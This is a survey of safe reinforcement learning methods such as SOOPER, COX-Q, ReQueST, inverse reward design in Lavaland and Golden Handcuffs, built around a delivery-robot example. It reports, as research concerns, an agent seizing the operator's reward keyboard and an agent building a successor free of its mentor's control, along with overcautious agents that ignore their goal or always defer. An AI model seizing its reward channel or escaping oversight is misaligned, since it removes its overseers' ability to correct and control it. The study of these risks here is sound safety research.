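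Too much caution can stop a policy from completing its task. In ten test runs per policy on CarButton2, the policy trained with the ordinary critic incurred no cost but never pressed the button. The conservative critic's policy succeeded in 80% of runs and USC's in all of them, but their average costs were 14.1 and 13.6, against a budget of 5. So USC did more to correct excessive caution than to keep the car within budget. Training with USC also took up to twice as long.

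### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A more selective critic still needs data about unfamiliar actions, and a common way to collect it is to add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. The agent then tries unfamiliar actions, keeps using those that turn out well, and lowers its estimates for those that turn out badly. But actions with uncertain rewards often have uncertain dangers too, so the bonus draws the agent toward situations where its safety model is least reliable. The natural fix is to estimate reward optimistically and danger pessimistically.

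*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses a method called SOOPER. The agent starts with a safe but mediocre policy, which it may have learned in a simulator or from old records, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the fallback.

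The delivery robot's fallback might be to return to the corridor. If the first ten metres of an alley and the way back have a pessimistic cost of 0.07, the robot can enter because that is within its budget of 0.2. It turns back if going another ten metres would bring the total to 0.2. The trip makes the robot's model of the first stretch more accurate, which usually lowers the pessimistic cost estimate and lets the robot go further next time.

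The agent plans its exploration in its learned model, where accidents do no real harm. A simulated run ends whenever the fallback policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more without it. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages it to visit places where its model is poor.

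The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. It also limits the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always following the best safe policy. Over N episodes, the regret grows no faster than:

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much the agent could learn about its surroundings from that much data. For the average loss per episode to shrink to zero under this bound, Γ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of N. The objection that a cautious agent never learns what is safe therefore fails in this setting.

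However, the guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The world's dynamics, rewards and costs must vary smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change, and the model's uncertainty must be wide enough to include how the world actually behaves. The fallback must be safe in every world the agent considers plausible, and from every state its future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. That last condition could fail in an alley too narrow to turn round in, for example. Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected cost, so accidents remain possible.

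SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback. No other method that met the constraint earned clearly more reward. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach its goal, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward over five training runs without breaking the constraint. It also stayed safe in simulation when random disturbances violated the assumptions about noise.

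A good fallback helps with learning as well as safety. In one navigation task, a fallback that only braked kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback that could already reach a larger goal. Agents that used either fallback only for protection and learned the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

A cautious agent can still make mistakes if its fallback policy is poor. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) used one exploration method with several learned safety policies. The agent made no mistakes in three training runs with the best safety policy and more than 25 with the worst. On a pole-balancing task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical failure, the safety policy's critics disagreed sharply, which suggests that the policy had little training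 in those situations. The paper proposes to keep training the safety policy during exploration.

### Exploring up to the budget

COX-Q, the 2026 method by Li and colleagues, has no fallback. It shifts the policy's usual action in a direction that looks promising and limits the size of the shift. When the estimated cost is within the budget, the direction depends only on an optimistic estimate of reward. When the estimate is over the budget, COX-Q removes any part of the direction that would lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost.

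If the shift would raise the cost of an action that is within the budget, its largest permitted size is:

(budget − estimated cost) / increase in cost per unit of shift.

If the cost budget is 0.2, the action's estimated cost is 0.15 and each unit of shift adds 0.1, the agent can shift the action by at most half a unit. If the action is already over the budget and the shift would raise its cost further, the agent doesn't shift it. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent real costs have been too high.

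The method is only partly pessimistic. The size limit uses the average cost estimate, with no margin for uncertainty, and when that estimate is over the budget, the direction depends on an optimistic lower bound on cost. The delivery robot's shortcut, estimated at 0.15, would count as within the budget, so only reward would determine the direction. The pessimism is in training, where the critics discard the lowest part of the predicted cost distribution or, in tasks where costs are rare, the policy trains on an upper bound instead. Li and colleagues prove that their formulas for the direction and size are optimal, but they offer no safety guarantee. They acknowledge that the method doesn't control costs effectively while the estimates are poor, especially early in training.

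The results reflect this. Once learning was under way, the training cost stayed close to or below the budget on four running tasks, where costs are frequent. On five navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the critics underestimated cost early on and the agent exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that biased cost estimates, rather than the exploration rule, are the main obstacle on the navigation tasks.

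They also tested COX-Q on simulated driving among other vehicles. ORAC, a 2025 method, is a useful comparison because it explores optimistically without limiting the cost. The table also includes CAL, the method by Wu and colleagues that uses an upper bound on cost. Each method had one training run per scenario and 2,000 test drives:

| | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
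| Overtaking: test collisions / timeouts | 186 / 1 | 97 / 887 | 99 / 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Intersection: test collisions / timeouts | 23 / 1 | 18 / 12 | 12 / 0 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| T-junction: test collisions / timeouts | 36 / 17 | 28 / 86 | 21 / 5 |

COX-Q had roughly half to two-thirds fewer unsafe events in training than ORAC and almost eliminated timeouts, while ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking drives in time. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training but more test collisions than COX-Q, which fits the idea that some exploration in training makes an agent safer later. With one training run each, the smaller differences could be due to chance. More than a thousand unsafe events per scenario would rule out training this way on a real road.

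*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy update pessimistic. Before each update, the method searches for a slightly altered policy that performs worse, computes a change that would improve it, and applies that change to the original policy. In a simplified analysis with actions drawn from a bell curve, this hardly changes what the agent learns from common actions. But for an action three standard deviations from the average, it makes the correction about 30% larger if the action turned out badly and about 24% smaller if it turned out well.

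The method is therefore slower to adopt good actions that are rare, which is another drawback of caution, but the effect seems small in practice. Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods on four simulated tasks, and it improved safety, reward or both. It also made runs with very high safety costs less common. SHAPO reduces the number of accidents, but the agent still needs some accidents to learn from.

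### Learning from imagined accidents

Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal can't avoid failure completely. People can provide another source of information by judging accidents that haven't happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It learns a simulator from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate trajectories, which a person labels. It then trains a reward model on the labels, and the agent plans with that model only after the person is satisfied with it.

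ReQueST chooses trajectories that are likely to expose mistakes in the predicted rewards. Some get different predictions from different models, some are unlike anything the person has labelled, and some have very low predicted rewards, which provides examples of danger. It also chooses trajectories with very high predicted rewards, because an agent would favour them. If one of these is actually dangerous, the person can correct the model before the agent acts on it.

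In a simple navigation task, a reward model trained on labels for imagined trajectories learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained on labels for real trajectories failed 75% of the time, because their training runs rarely went near the trap. But Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour imagined trajectories, and they used a program in place of a human labeller. The method also relied on recordings of random movements, which could themselves have been unsafe.

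*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, and judging imagined clips took another 10 hours. The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent collected all three, but it fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid the edge.

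ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20. The contractors caused all the remaining ones by making mistakes while they explored. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the contractors' unsafe runs from the data, the agent was about as safe as before. The falls were virtual, but with a real cliff the method would have moved the danger from the robot to the people demonstrating safe behaviour. The method also requires people to recognise danger, and it works best if there are warning signs before the harm, but there are almost none before a robot drops a porcelain cup on a stone floor.

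With imagined trajectories, a person could tell the delivery robot that a collision in the alley is harmful, but not whether collisions happen on 15% or 40% of trips. That frequency depends on the alley, and the learned simulator gets it right only if its data contain that information.

### Nine supervised trips

The designers may therefore have to send the robot down the shortcut under supervision. Suppose it completes nine trips without an accident. The 95% upper bound on the accident probability p is then the solution of:

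(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05,

which is about 0.28. This is below the break-even value of 0.3, so the robot can start using the shortcut. Eight trips would not be enough, because the bound would be 0.31.

The dangerous shortcut is unlikely to pass the test. If its true accident probability is 0.4, the chance of nine trips without an accident is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. With ten such shortcuts, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%, so designers choosing among many routes would need a stricter test.

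But the test also rejects most acceptable shortcuts. A shortcut with a true probability of 0.15 passes only about 23% of the time (0.85⁹). In the other 77% of cases, the robot goes back to the corridor and loses 3 units per trip, just as it would have without the test.

More trips make the test more accurate but cause more accidents. Suppose the designers allow 50 trips and accept the shortcut if there are at most nine accidents, which also puts the 95% upper bound below 0.3. The acceptable shortcut then passes about 79% of the time, and the dangerous one less than 0.1% of the time. The nine-trip test can stop at the first accident, so it never causes more than one. The longer test causes about seven accidents on the acceptable shortcut and about ten on the dangerous one, even if it stops as soon as the result is certain.

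At λ = 20, seven accidents carry a penalty of 140 units, and the robot gains 3 units on every later trip if the shortcut passes. By this calculation, the longer test is easily worth running for a robot that will make thousands of deliveries. But the gains and losses fall on different people. The firm and its customers benefit from faster deliveries, while anyone in the alley during the trials may be hurt, and a single λ does not show whether those people agreed to the risk.

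The number of trips needed also grows quickly as the standard becomes stricter. The robot needs 14 trips without an accident to get the bound below the budget of 0.2, and on the acceptable shortcut it would achieve that only 10% of the time. To show that accidents happen on fewer than one trip in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 trips without one.

The designers can reduce the harm by closing the alley to pedestrians or running the trials at low speed, but the results then apply less to ordinary deliveries. A supervisor who takes over before a collision protects people without changing the route, but the designers then have to count each takeover as an accident.

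## Caution in situations the designer did not foresee

Designers can measure a danger on supervised trips only if they know what to count. Every method so far has depended on somebody writing a cost function, labelling unsafe runs or training a filter on harmful examples. If nobody thinks of a danger, the cost function leaves it out, and a cost critic can correctly predict a cost of zero for a disaster. An upper confidence bound on that cost doesn't help, because the cost itself may not be uncertain. The uncertainty is about what the designers would have wanted if they had thought of the danger.

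### A reward written for a world without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. The reward works well on that terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and drives into it because that route is shorter.

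Suppose Alice's reward gives 20 for reaching the target and deducts 1 for each step and another 2 for each grass cell. Her training map has a ten-step dirt path and a six-step shortcut over four grass cells. The path scores 10 and the shortcut 6, so the robot takes the path, as Alice intended. The real map has a ten-step dirt path and a six-step route through two lava cells. Her reward deducts nothing extra for lava, so the lava route scores 14 and the path 10.

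The agent would have behaved the same way on the training map if Alice's reward had included a huge penalty for lava or a bonus for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the reward she wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the map she wrote it for.

### Inferring what the designer meant

Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. In symbols:

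P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is how much the resulting behaviour on the training map is worth under the true reward, and a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In the example, suppose Alice chose between writing a grass penalty of 2 and writing none. The robot takes the path if she writes the penalty and crosses the grass if she doesn't. If she really loses 2 for each grass cell the robot crosses, the path is worth 10 and the shortcut 6. With β at 0.5, she then writes the penalty with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If she doesn't mind the robot crossing grass, the shortcut is worth 14, and she writes the penalty with probability 12%. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is an 88% chance that she minds, given that she wrote the penalty.

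Now suppose the true value of a lava cell is −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so these values don't affect any of the figures above. The robot has learned about grass but still assigns each lava value a probability of one third.

The exact calculation is impractical when there are many possible rewards, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling a limited set of alternative rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour on the training map as if Alice had demonstrated it herself.

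### Why uncertainty alone isn't enough

A robot that maximises the average reward over these possibilities still crosses the lava. The lava route is worth −6, 14 or 34, an average of 14, while the path is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average reward function, so the robot ignores the uncertainty it inferred. Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), likewise says that the expected reward of lava is still zero and that avoiding it requires risk-averse planning.

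This holds when the robot has to decide without learning more. If it could ask Alice about lava first, it would take the better route in each case and earn 10, 14 or 34, an average of 19.3. Even a robot that maximises average reward would give up as much as 5.3 to ask.

The result also depends on the good and bad values a lava cell could have balancing out. If the worst value were −100 instead of −10, the average would be −30, the lava route would score −46, and the robot would take the path even without a special rule for risk.

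### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The risk-averse method draws a set of possible reward functions from the robot's beliefs and chooses the route with the best worst case:

choose the route that maximises the minimum of R_w(route) over the sampled rewards w.

The worst case for the lava route is −6 and the path is worth 10 in every case, so the robot takes the path.

The robot can take the worst case over the whole route or separately for each cell. Suppose it has sampled two reward functions, one that gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another that reverses the values. A route that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both, so the worst case over the whole route is also 0, and the robot has no reason to avoid it. If the robot takes the worst case for each cell, the lava and the ice each count as −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the cell-by-cell version substantially more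 robust, probably because they drew too few samples to include a reward function that penalized every unfamiliar terrain at once.

Comparing actions by their worst case also requires a reference point. Suppose action A is worth 5 under one possible reward function and 1 under another, while action B is worth 0 under the first and 2 under the second. A has the better worst case, 1 against 0. Measuring both actions relative to B doesn't change which action each reward function prefers, but A is then worth 5 or −1 and B is worth 0 in both cases, so B has the better worst case.

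If the reward for the robot's starting position is set to zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. In preliminary tests, using typical behaviour from training as the zero-reward reference worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps usually still offered a route much like those in training, so another task might need a different reference.

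### What the Lavaland experiments found

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a sensor signal for lava, but the written reward gave that signal an arbitrary weight. In another, two sets of sensors agreed about every cell in training, but lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. A robot that relied on the wrong set would head for the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in these conditions and went to the target that both sets agreed on.

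Two harder conditions had no direct indicator of lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer used samples from only dirt, grass and target cells. When the reward was a linear function of the 50 numbers, the results were similar to those in the simple conditions. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Forcing new terrain into old categories also discards much of the evidence that it is new, which is a reason to be wary of safety models with a fixed list of known harms.

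The method needs at least one candidate reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by the red, green and blue in its camera image, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

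### Asking for help with unfamiliar images

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea on images. The agent saw a handwritten digit and could either name it, earning 1 if correct and 0 if not, or ask for help and always earn 0.25. After training the agent, the researchers showed it images of clothes and letters. An agent that trusted a single learned reward model asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images, because the model usually predicted a higher reward for naming at least one of the ten digits than for asking for help.

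The most cautious agent repeatedly sampled 20 reward models from an ensemble and improved its policy under the worst of them. When it planned for each image separately, it asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it didn't ask about resembled digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked for help with only about 2% of ordinary digits, which were familiar to it.

When the agent had to find one policy for all the clothing images together, it asked for help with only 29% of them. The reward model that is worst for the whole collection isn't the worst for every image, just as the worst case for a whole route may not reflect the danger of one cell.

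However, agents don't always need to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies a plant-watering robot that sees its reward only some of the time. A learned reward model often let the robot behave almost optimally where it had never received a reward. In other cases the model extrapolated wrongly and led to undesirable behaviour, so the researchers added the same kind of worst-case planning.

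### Learning about new features in batches

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines caution with questions to the designer. The robot collects a batch of maps it has encountered in use. For each map, a person sees several possible reward functions and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour there. The robot updates its beliefs after each answer and carries them over to the next batch. A designer who never thought of lava can therefore correct the reward once lava appears on a map, but the robot must handle its first encounter with lava without help.

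For that period, Liampas compared taking the worst case in each cell with a penalty on variance:

score of a cell = average reward − c × variance of the reward.

Among the settings tested, a variance penalty with c = 1 best balanced reward and certainty. In the lava example, each lava cell has an average value of 0 and a variance of about 67, so the lava route scores 14 − 2 × 67 = −120, far below the path's 10.

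The right c depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the variance by 10,000, so the lava route would score about 0.127 and the path 0.1, and the robot would cross. Penalizing variance also penalizes good surprises. If an unfamiliar cell were equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, it could do no harm, but it would score 10 − 100 = −90. Under the worst-case rule, the cell would score 0 and the robot could cross.

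On 12-by-12 grids, the robot identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. An earlier method that asked about a single map came close after about 50 questions but never identified it completely. When each new batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers. While the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's reward had roughly half the variance of that of a planner that maximised average reward.

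The answers came from a program that knew the true reward. If people answered instead, the robot would probably need to ask more questions and would get more wrong answers. Liampas also reports "blindness to success", in which the robot stays somewhere safe and ignores its goal. With a large enough c, the robot could even choose a harmful action because that action's reward was certain.

### Golden handcuffs

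In the lava example, a robot that maximises average reward can still avoid danger if it considers a sufficiently terrible outcome possible. A 2026 design called Golden Handcuffs applies this idea to an idealised agent that can consider every computable world. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number.

Suppose familiar behaviour has been earning 0.9 per step, and a new scheme promises 1. If the agent thought the worst outcome was earning 0 forever, it would try the scheme as long as the chance of that was below 10%. With L at 1,000, the worst outcome is earning −1,000 forever. If its probability is p, the scheme is worth 1 − 1,001p, so the agent tries it only if p is below about one in 10,000. Steady high rewards make the agent more cautious, because they are evidence that familiar behaviour is safe and they give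 the agent more to lose. Similarly, employees with "golden handcuffs" have benefits too good to risk by leaving.

A mentor, a person or policy that the designers trust, takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Real rewards are never negative, so such a prediction comes only from the agent's uncertainty. When L is 1,000, a 0.2% probability of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the takeover.

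Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The probability that a mentor session starts at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Sessions slowly get longer. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a session at step one million lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be acting about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, this would fall to about 4%.

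### The capability theorem

The capability theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor over time. The shortfall at each step is the value the best mentor could expect if it took over at that point, minus the agent's own expected value, or zero if the agent does at least as well. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than about T^(2/3) × log T, so the average squared shortfall shrinks towards zero.

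The theorem assumes that real rewards are never negative and that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment a positive weight, w. The expected number of takeovers caused by low predicted value is then at most:

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

This limit doesn't grow with time, but it can be very large. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about 7 million. One part of the limit on the squared differences also grows with the cube of L, so a more cautious agent may take far longer to match its mentors.

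The theorem's comparison starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent breaks something that a mentor would also need, the expected values of both fall, and the comparison may not reflect the loss. The safety theorem deals with preventing such mistakes.

### The safety theorem

The safety theorem applies to events that a program can recognise from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. For any such event, if L is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

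The proof relies on the agent's initial beliefs, which cover every computable world and give more weight to simpler ones. For any event that has never happened, they include a world that behaves like the real one until the event and then gives a reward of −L forever, so no past experience can count against it. If a program needs K bits to recognise the event, this world has a relative weight of at least about 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the possible loss is large enough to make the agent defer to a mentor.

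In Lavaland, "the robot has entered a kind of cell it has never entered before" might take few bits to describe. Recognising that a delivery robot has injured somebody, from camera images alone, could take thousands. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so covering events that need 30 more bits means raising L about a billionfold. The limit on takeovers rises equally, from 7 million to more than 7 million billion. The actual number of takeovers could be much smaller than this worst-case limit, but the theorems don't establish that one agent can both be safe against complicated harms and soon work without its mentors.

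### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Golden Handcuffs builds on an agent by Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the paper behind the forum post. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them, as the risk-averse robot does in Lavaland. (This β measures pessimism and has nothing to do with the designer's reliability.)

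At each step the agent also samples one model of the world and one model of its mentor, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. The agent defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero for every policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

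Their safety proof also uses a doomed copy of the world, in which rewards are zero forever after the event. If the copy is among the models the agent keeps, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most:

(1 − β) / (initial weight of the doomed copy).

If that weight is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Golden Handcuffs replaces the worst case with an average that includes extreme losses. Its guarantee is absolute once L is large enough, and its capability theorem also gives a rate of improvement, whereas Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens eventually.

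Such an agent can do more than imitate its mentor, because it can make better use of familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor that tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. At any level of pessimism, their agent ends up choosing the higher-reward action more than half the time. The example is too simple to show how much the agent would improve on a person.

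Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator enters the reward at a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or on the keys pressed. An agent that maximises average reward could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect a low reward from this in the worst case, because the operator would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say this argument needs more rigour.

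### Novelty, mentors and competence

The guarantees protect against simple events with no precedent, which are not always the dangerous ones. A delivery robot may call a mentor needlessly when the corridor gets a new floor colour, yet drive onto a frozen puddle because it looks exactly like the ordinary puddles the robot has driven through before. Golden Handcuffs accepts that the agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions will be unavailable to it.

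This also limits how far the agent can surpass its mentors. If a result is simple to describe but beyond any mentor's ability, the safety theorem rules it out as firmly as it rules out a disaster. The developers suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. Cohen has the same worry about the 2020 agent, writing that it might never become particularly superhuman at a level of pessimism high enough to make it safe. Shah adds that it may end up always deferring.

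The mentors have to act safely in whatever situation they take over. A careful driver might never take the delivery robot into an alley at full speed, but could have to take over when it is already speeding through one. The developers say researchers need to study how feasible safe mentoring is under these conditions. If a mentor does cause a harmful event, the protection against repeating it weakens each time the event happens, though a larger L makes the protection last longer.

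They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The safety theorem would rule this out if building a successor were simple enough to recognise, but it would be hard to decide whether, for example, a program that copies a few useful routines to another machine has built one.

### From the ideal agent to a real one

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, because the agent's beliefs cover every computable world. Cohen and Hutter's agent can restrict itself to worlds that a computer can simulate within fixed limits on time and memory. It is then safe against events that are quick enough to recognise, but it is still far too slow for practical use unless the set of worlds is very simple.

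Golden Handcuffs expresses hope that existing machine learning can be adapted, citing work that attributes the success of deep networks to how well they approximate this kind of ideal reasoning. It also says the trade-off between performance and safety needs experimental testing. Cohen suggests replacing the worst case over all models with an adversary, which would search for a simple model that explains past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

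An approximation could easily lose the part of the design that makes it safe. The proofs require a doomed world for every simple event that hasn't happened. An ensemble of reward models has no such guarantee, because its members can all make the same mistake, as cost critics can.
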